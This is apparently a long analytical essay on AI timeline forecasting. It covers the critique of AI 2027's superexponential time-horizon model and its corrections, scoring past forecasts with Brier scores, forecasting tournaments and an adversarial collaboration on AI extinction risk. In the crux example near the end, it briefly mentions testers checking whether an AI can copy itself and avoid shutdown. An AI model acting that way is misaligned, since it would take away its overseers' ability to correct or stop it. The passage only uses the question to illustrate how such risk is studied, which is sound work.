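### A curve that ends on a fixed date

Titotal's central objection concerns the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for all the doublings is:

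4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The doubling times always add up to ten times the first one. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so a curve that starts in April 2025 reaches an infinite horizon at the start of 2029. After t months, the horizon is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), where the exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. The table compares this curve with steady doubling and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

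| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 | 23 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 29 | 45 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 40 | 90 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 43 | 135 |

A curve that goes to infinity can still be usable. Titotal accepts that it could be a fair approximation over a short period, and AI 2027 uses it only until it reaches the threshold for a superhuman coder. The more serious problem is that the starting point hardly affects the result. A Reddit user reran the simulation with an initial horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. On the curve alone, an AI with a 15-minute horizon reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold after about 37 months, and an AI with a horizon 60 billion times shorter gets there only about eight months later. With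 steady doubling, the same reduction would add more than 13 years.

The threshold hardly matters either. Lifland's is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but the curve takes less than eight months to rise from one to the other. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the 4.5 months and the 10%. The simulations varied the 4.5 months between runs but kept the 10% fixed, though it matters just as much. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the curve would reach infinity in late 2032, and if each took 20% less, in early 2027.

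### Earlier data and rival stories

A model of progress should produce sensible results for past years. When titotal ran the forecast's formula for AI's contribution to research back to 2022, it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The forecast also applied the speed-up to its "exponential" option, making that option faster than exponential too.

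The critique also found that a graph on the AI 2027 site didn't come from the forecasting model. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared the graph to show that new AIs were keeping to the forecast. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, not 10% as in the model. Lifland confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. After comparing it with simulation runs that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it wasn't representative. Checking new AIs against the graph therefore didn't test the model's forecast.

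The write-up of the benchmarks-and-gaps method also differed from its code. In the write-up, the forecasters fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, with a guessed ceiling a third above the best human score. The simulation used dates they had entered by hand instead of the fitted result. Titotal first called this a clear-cut falsehood and said the write-up left out those dates. After finding them in one of its tables, Titotal withdrew the charge but still said the text was misleading.

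Finally, titotal drew six curves through METR's data, each with a plausible story. In one, the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 continues, which gives a superhuman coder in mid-2027 by Jurkovic's threshold and mid-2029 by Lifland's. METR's slower long-run trend gives 2031 and 2035 by the same thresholds. In another, growth levels off and a superhuman coder never arrives. Titotal endorsed none of them. With only 11 data points, even two curves with three adjustable numbers each could fit almost equally well and then diverge, with one reaching an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. A good fit was therefore almost no evidence for 2027, though this doesn't show that 2027 was wrong.

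### What the authors conceded and what they kept

Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied that the critique wasn't strong enough to move their overall median much, though Lifland later edited the comment to say that it might. In the full response, published later in 2025, they said that the model fit past research speeds poorly largely because of a bug, and that fixing the mistakes titotal had found made the median nine months later. Those fixes, along with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own, moved the median for the time-horizon method with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

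The authors called this normal for a young field and denied that the model had been "bad". They have a point about the 30%, which is still high enough to matter to anyone making plans. But the forecast's median moved by 27 months when people checked it, so it wasn't reliable enough to justify putting a date in the title.

The forecasters kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR measures tasks by how long people take. To reach that with finite computing power and algorithmic progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This answers titotal's complaint that infinite horizons make no sense. But as support for this particular curve, it is an appeal to the limit, because it doesn't show whether the speeding-up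 starts at horizons of 15 minutes or 15 years, or whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The forecasters had admitted in the original write-up that it was unclear how much the argument showed about the range being forecast.

Their other argument is that doublings in that range should be easier than earlier ones, because a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. Titotal doubted this because an amateur can get through a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long job takes experience, and because AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Neither side had measurements to support its argument.

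On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up. The new model still used METR's horizons to estimate how much progress the coder would need. By August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said the horizon method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew which horizon was enough and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve.

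A simplified version of the uplift method is easy to check. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.04, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the growth would take 44 months. The starting value changes the result by almost two years, as one would expect.

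### The quarrel over manners

Five days after the critique appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised its detail and its engagement with the forecast's authors. He complained that people who read only its beginning and conclusion got "vibes" instead of the careful argument in the full text. He also objected to the word "bad" in the title, which he saw as an attempt to lower the standing of AI 2027.

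In the long comment thread that followed, one reader called this a double standard, because AI 2027 had used gripping storytelling and a publicity campaign to raise the standing of short timelines. Another thought a title about made-up graphs would have been better, since it would at least have made a claim that people could check. A third answered that the graphs were only a small part of the critique. The first reader looked through older posts, found that most had neutral titles, and softened the criticism a little.

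"Bad" seems a fair description of the timelines model published in April 2025, both to insiders and to readers who echo others' opinions, only if they look at the details. A bug shifted the forecast by nine months, one graph didn't come from any model, and one curve barely depended on its starting point.

Applying the word to all of AI 2027 would be unfair, because titotal didn't examine the scenario or the takeoff forecast. The argument over the title didn't change anyone's estimate of when a superhuman coder would arrive.

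Vividness matters more, because a detailed story often feels more believable than a vague one even though it is less likely to be true. If a story has 20 details and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all of them come true is about 12%. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepted that vague statements are more likely to be true than detailed ones, but thought it valuable to work through specific possibilities even when a particular one is unlikely.

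The supplements probably added to that feeling. One commenter said that most people he had talked to outside AI research were very surprised to learn that the models hadn't generated the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland then tried to reconstruct what had happened. They had written the story and the supplements in parallel. Estimates of computing power went straight into the story, while the timelines model served mostly as a check on whether 2027 was plausible. That model got perhaps 5% as much effort as the story, and almost none of the story's many reviewers looked at it. The authors compare their project to war games about Taiwan, which help armies prepare without predicting the war. This is a good defence of the story, but it doesn't cover the forecast's median date, since war games don't usually include one.

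Titotal declined to offer a rival model and advised people to make plans that would survive extreme uncertainty. The authors answered that nobody can avoid estimating. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is betting on when AI will be able to do legal work, whether or not they put a number on it. *The practical value of flawed models*, an outside reply, praised titotal's technical work but argued that the conclusions about forecasting were much too confident. A commenter on the other side cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake America's as an example of a model that was worse than none.

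A critic can show that a model is unsound without offering a forecast. But titotal also advised against plans that could "blow up in your face", and that advice depends on which outcomes are likely enough to plan for. A rough range would have been enough to support it. The critique also ended by confidently predicting, without an argument, that a software-only intelligence explosion wouldn't work.

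### How close the forecast was by late 2026

An early outside grading, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that events were about a month behind the story in September 2025. Only about six months had passed since publication, so events were moving at roughly 83% of the forecast pace. The grader also noted that the graded predictions were the easiest to verify.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so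 the authors averaged by category.

The time horizon result shows why the mistaken graph mattered. Horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph. The same data could therefore suggest that progress was close to the AI 2027 forecast or about a third slower, depending on which comparison was used.

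By July Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and in August the authors gave a range of 70% to 90%. They also listed clear misses: China hadn't merged its AI projects, security at the leading American companies was weaker than in the story, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI. The estimated speed-up of AI research was further behind than the other measures, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025.

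Three months later that measure seemed to be ahead. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the story. METR's assessment changed their view greatly, and all of them now expected a superhuman AI *researcher*, a more demanding milestone than the coder, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

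This evidence is important but uncertain. It covers one company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. In the story, AI software research goes 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If half of all progress comes from extra computing power, as the original model assumed, overall progress in the story is about 1.45 times as fast, so a true figure of 1.3 would mean that real progress was behind the story again. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

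Two responses that month questioned how far the authors had moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments probably explained part of the acceleration. He also pointed out that METR had studied the automation of AI research, which doesn't show that an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. People who expect a long delay between the two had already been disputing that inference.

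### Soundness, accuracy and improvement

The April 2025 timelines model was unsound. The forecasters gave little support for its most influential curve, didn't check it against the past, and publicised a graph that didn't represent it. But they also published their code and offered money for corrections, which is how titotal and Johnson could find so much wrong with the model.

The forecast has still been fairly close so far, closer than the model's flaws would suggest, but its main claims can't be checked until 2027. If a superhuman researcher arrives that year, the faulty version of the time-horizon method will have been more accurate than the corrected one, which had a median of November 2029. That wouldn't show that the curve was sound, since errors can cancel out. The much better model of August 2026 did badly on its first large test. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive,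 it had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the authors inferred in November. Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the model's runs that matched the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But a surprise that large is also a reason to doubt the model or the measurement, and the authors did go on to ask where the model had gone wrong.

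The debate clearly improved the model by removing a bug and a bad argument and making the authors pay more attention to whether their curves fit the past, but there is much less sign that it improved the forecast. After the December 2025 model, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 they had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because new AI models had kept to METR's faster trend. Part of Kokotajlo's change was a judgement call: impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the time horizon he thought a coder would need from three years to one, which brings his date forward by about six months at his doubling time of four months. In November, METR's report moved them most. New measurements had shifted their dates by years in each case, which no forum argument had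 done since the corrections of 2025.

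## Score past forecasts without choosing the winners afterwards

The AI 2027 forecasters publicly graded their own predictions, including the misses. In most arguments about takeoff, people use track records much more selectively. An enthusiast recalls that AI researchers thought machines were decades away from solving a famous mathematical problem, while a sceptic recalls Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both recall the forecasts accurately, but each chose an example after seeing how it turned out. To learn who forecasts well, you have to choose the forecasts before the results come in and score them all by the same rule.

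### How to score a probability

The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.2² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying 50% on every question scores 0.25.

Suppose three people forecast the same ten AI milestones, and three of those milestones happen. In the "right calls" column, any forecast above 50% counts as a yes.

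| Forecaster | Forecasts | Right calls | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% for all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% for four (three happened), 10% for six (none happened) | 9 of 10 | 0.09 |
| Cleo | 90% for four (two happened), 10% for six (one happened) | 7 of 10 | 0.25 |

Ana and Cleo made the same number of correct calls, but Cleo was so confident in her wrong ones that she scored no better than someone who always says 50%. Ana is perfectly calibrated, meaning events she rates at 30% happen 30% of the time, but she couldn't tell the likely milestones from the unlikely ones. Ben could, so he has by far the best score, even though one of his four confident forecasts failed.

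Judging someone's calibration takes many forecasts. If they give an event a 10% chance and it happens, they may have been badly wrong, or this may be the one case in ten that they should expect. Scores are also only comparable on the same questions, because anyone can get a nearly perfect score on easy ones, such as whether AI will overtake humanity within the next week.

Forecasting tournaments use Brier scores, where lower is better, to identify superforecasters, the people with the best records. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), they are about 1.5% of a group of volunteers, and their pooled forecasts had a Brier score about a quarter lower than those of ordinary participants. But they achieved this on clear, carefully worded questions, and takeoff is a much messier subject.

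### Vivid misses, vague hits and moved standards

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) grades what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By 15 August it had settled five of twelve and marked only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were predictions that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

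Predictions often get attention because they are extreme, and extreme predictions fail more often than others by the same people, so a success rate of 20% may make these forecasters look worse than they are. Marking predictions as hits or misses also hides how wrong they were. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, made the prediction about code, and by June 2026 his own company had passed 80%. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked instead at how late predictions came true, and judged company leaders much less harshly. He thinks it would have worked pretty well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take between six and eighteen. Both assessments can be right, because a prediction can miss its deadline and still come true a year later. Neither is a Brier score, which would require the leaders to have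 given probabilities.

Vague wording causes trouble even for careful forecasters. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI could write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. Cotra decided that AI had clearly met the milestone, as she recounts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Readers objected that AI still couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper. The wording supported them, but she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. She settled on calling the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". Her score on this question is 0.64 by her reading and 0.04 by theirs, so her forecast looks either poor or excellent depending on how one phrase is interpreted.

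People also change the standard after AI has met it, which is known as moving the goalposts. A sceptic might say that a test requires real understanding, then call it mere pattern-matching once a machine passes. An enthusiast might predict human-level AI by a certain year, then redefine it as whatever exists when the year arrives. Some tests do turn out to measure the wrong thing, so changing a standard can be reasonable, but the person needs to have drawn the distinction beforehand. Todd gave a 7% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics. One reason he gave was that AI might be much worse at new insights than at hard problems with known answers. If he had first thought of that after AI did well on the known problems, it would have looked like an excuse. Because he used it to make a forecast,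 events could refute it, and they did in September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, found by its AI.

People often use the same event to condemn whole groups. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving such a problem, which was a huge miss. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at an earlier survey, in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 specific milestones, and found that overall they had got the pace "just right". Quoting only one of these surveys can make the field look either hopeless or excellent at forecasting.

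### What the 2022 tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is harder to misuse, because its organisers chose the questions years before anyone knew the answers. Over four months in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group. The organisers then merged teams of superforecasters and experts, who debated the questions and forecast individually again. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that participants could win prizes for good written reasons. On questions too distant to settle, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled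 forecasters will say. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the debate barely changed either side's views.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

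| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%, so their Brier scores would be 0.95 and 0.84, which are both terrible. These scores are close even though the fair betting odds would be very different, at about 42 to 1 against and 11 to 1 against. Brier scores are therefore poor at distinguishing between forecasts of unlikely events, and many people consider a fast takeoff unlikely.

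Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason may be that experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology, where much less progress occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts' high expectations of technology made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Citing only the AI questions would therefore make experts look like better forecasters than superforecasters, and citing only these climate questions would make them look worse.

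Individual participants easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate, but still not clearly better than the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Their success is a good reason to start a short-range forecast from the current trend, but it is little evidence about takeoff, because a rule that never predicts a break in the trend will score very well until a break happens.

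### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A very different group forecast AI progress in 2025 for a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. The 421 participants came mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
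|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; 1 is an expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

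Most of the benchmark forecasts were close. Some forecasters whose Cybench predictions were too low had expected companies to withhold high scores for fear of scrutiny, so they misjudged what companies would publish rather than what AI could do.

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly a factor of two, partly because the survey gave forecasters a starting figure that was too low. That figure was $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster in effect expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion, which is much closer to the actual revenue but still well short.

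The FrontierMath forecasts also aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and o3 scored 24%, so people who answered after the announcement had a much easier question. Cotra answered about a week before it, and FrontierMath was the only benchmark on which her forecast was too low. On the others she expected *more* progress than there was, according to her January post on Planned Obsolescence. She also missed badly on revenue, predicting only about $17 billion, but still came third out of the survey's 421 forecasters.

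In January 2026 she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. When she reviewed them in August, AI had clearly managed two of the easier ones, playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a passable visual novel. Whether it could organise a child's birthday party was unclear, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding. If the year had ended that day, counting only the two clear successes would have given her a Brier score of 0.22. Also counting the visual novel, the party and a mathematics paper would have given 0.16. AI would then have managed four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, exactly as her probabilities implied. But more than four months remained, and she judged that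 milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Mid-year reviews are biased towards finding that forecasters underestimated AI progress. A prediction that AI will do something by December can come true in August but can't fail until the year is over, so successes are counted before failures. Cotra tried to judge how far along each task was, so this bias isn't enough to dismiss her finding, but it is a reason to score the whole list again in January.

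Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked participants to forecast METR's longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was 24 minutes short of the superforecasters' median, though people have described it as AI reaching their forecast in May. The result is still strong evidence that their forecast was too low, because more than seven months remained. Since the survey stayed open for three more days, some participants may have answered after seeing METR's figure.

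The best trend to extrapolate can be much clearer in hindsight than it was when the forecast was made. Cotra's 24-hour forecast for the 50% horizon relied mainly on METR's long-run trend. She later calculated that the trend since 2024 gave 43 hours and the trend for 2025 alone gave 54. She thinks she should have relied on the latest year, and METR's November estimate of about a working week fits the shorter periods better. But in January nobody could be sure that the faster growth would last, and always using the latest year would work poorly when a trend is about to slow.

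Todd gives the same reason for his own errors. He had often aimed halfway between the old trend and the faster one. In August 2025 he joined the institute's forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Of the five formal forecasts he reviewed, three were within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too slow. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too optimistic. Superforecasters had predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, which passed $100 billion in July.

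Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the furthest off, AI experts as somewhat better, and company leaders as slightly too optimistic. The first three groups answered many of the same questions on the panel, so their ranking is fairly reliable for this period. The leaders' place is less certain because it is based on public statements they chose to make. The comparison also covers only 18 months of unusually fast AI progress, which favours anyone who tends to expect rapid progress.

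### Do slow forecasts make a fast takeoff likely?

Forecasters keep underestimating AI, but most of the questions they were forecasting were about when AI would reach a given level, not how fast it would improve once it did the research itself. Their record therefore doesn't show that they are underestimating takeoff too, though people often argue that it does. AI could beat every forecast from 2022 by improving at a steady pace that was faster than forecasters expected. Revenue is even less relevant to takeoff, since it depends on how many customers want the product.

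The results also don't distinguish between people with different views of the future. In the 2025 survey, participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that Eli Lifland of AI 2027 and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects a much slower transition, disagree mainly about what benchmark scores mean, so a high benchmark score doesn't refute either of them. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions was not clearly related to how dangerous people thought the century would be.

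A list of misses can also look like more evidence than it is. The four AI questions in the tournament all depended on how good language models would become. If the errors on any two of them have a correlation of 0.8, the average of the four is about as informative as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent questions. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance and thinks forecasters are 1.5 times as likely to underestimate benchmarks if one is coming as they are if it isn't. A single surprise should raise the 20% to 27%. Counting the four questions as separate surprises would raise it to 56%, and the extra 29 points would come from counting the same news several times.

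However, repeated errors in one direction should change people's minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the contests in forecasting AI benchmarks that the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Progress on tests such as MATH far exceeded most predictions. Machine learning researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The 2022 tournament and Todd's comparison showed the same tendency on other questions and in other years. Bad luck is a poor explanation for this pattern, so anyone who made those errors should raise their next benchmark forecast.

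The record is also a reason to defer less to superforecasters about takeoff itself. Participants in the tournament estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2.75%, compared with 19% among the few experts who answered. We can't score these forecasts until such growth happens or 2100 passes, but we can check whether superforecasters' answers are consistent. In a follow-up survey, they gave such growth a 3% chance by 2100 and a 3.8% chance by 2070. It can't be less likely over the longer period, so at least some of them can't have thought the question through. Someone who had dismissed fast takeoff because superforecasters did should now be less sure, though this doesn't show that a high estimate is correct.

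The errors haven't all been in one direction either. Open Philanthropy's analysis of an earlier tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting site, found that participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Forecasters also learn from past errors. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Moving that date even earlier because past forecasts were too slow might correct for the same mistake twice.

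Cotra had given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. Her milestones arrived early, but she doesn't think she should mechanically raise such estimates in response. She had chosen those tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The same is true of most benchmarks, so AI is likely to do well on them before it can do the open-ended work that full automation requires. A surprise about how much AI speeds up research, like the one in METR's November report on Anthropic, is better evidence about takeoff than an AI winning a mathematics medal.

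## See what happened when opponents argued under rules

The Forecasting Research Institute has run projects on AI in which moderators were present and participants were paid to learn what the other side thought. Forum arguments rarely have a moderator, and nobody pays the participants to do this, so these projects are some of the best evidence on whether careful argument brings people closer on AI. The projects were mostly about the risk of catastrophe, but much of the disagreement depended on how fast AI would surpass people.

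### Paying people to persuade each other

The 2022 tournament, whose participants underestimated the pace of AI progress, rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A superforecaster who thought the experts were alarmist therefore had a reason to explain why in terms an expert might accept.

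Arguing under rules had little effect. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much wider for AI.

Critics blamed the way the tournament worked. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had too many other questions to think about. One participant said that team discussions had tailed off, and another hadn't noticed anyone with much expertise in machine learning. The institute listed four possible explanations: too little engagement or understanding, different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the long run, and deeper differences in worldview. It then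 designed a second project to test them.

### Eight weeks with chosen opponents

The second project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it with 22 people in April and May 2023 and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

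The organisers paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and met an opponent on a video call every two weeks, usually with a moderator. On these calls, each had to summarise the other's views. Sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for at least a million years.

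| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, but the arguments seem to explain little of that. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously, which they could have learned from the news. Only one gave a reason that might have come from the debate, which was how often other species died out after humans appeared. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so even this small effect is uncertain.

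Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. When the organisers asked for the best arguments on each side, each group's list of the other side's arguments largely matched the list that side had written. Both groups knew, for example, that sceptics thought killing literally everyone would be very hard. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and a person can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues call the overlap only moderate evidence against the first explanation.

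Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't reliably change minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in one whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that both theories had evolved a bit. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, but people who disagree about the year 2100 can't run one on it.

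### What a crux is worth

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. People usually judge a crux by how much a "yes" would move them. Rosenberg and colleagues also considered how likely a "yes" was, since people are unlikely to learn much from asking about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen.

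Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and Bob puts it at 1%. They consider whether testers will find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The figures below combine two illustrations from the study.

| | Alice | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 35% | 20% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 28% | 3.4% | 24.6 points |
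| Chance of catastrophe if no | 15.7% | 0.4% | 15.3 points |

Each person's two conditional estimates have to average out to their present one. For Alice, 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20.

The value of the question to one person is the share of their uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. The usual measure of uncertainty about a probability p is:

H(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Alice's is 0.500 now and would average 0.490 once she knew the answer, so the question removes about 2% of it. Bob starts with much less uncertainty, so the same question removes about 9% of his, even though his forecast would move by less than three points. Some questions remove none of a particular person's uncertainty. In the study's published data (the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*), a sceptic called Eve gave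 a 3% chance of catastrophe whether or not AI caused severe cyberattacks.

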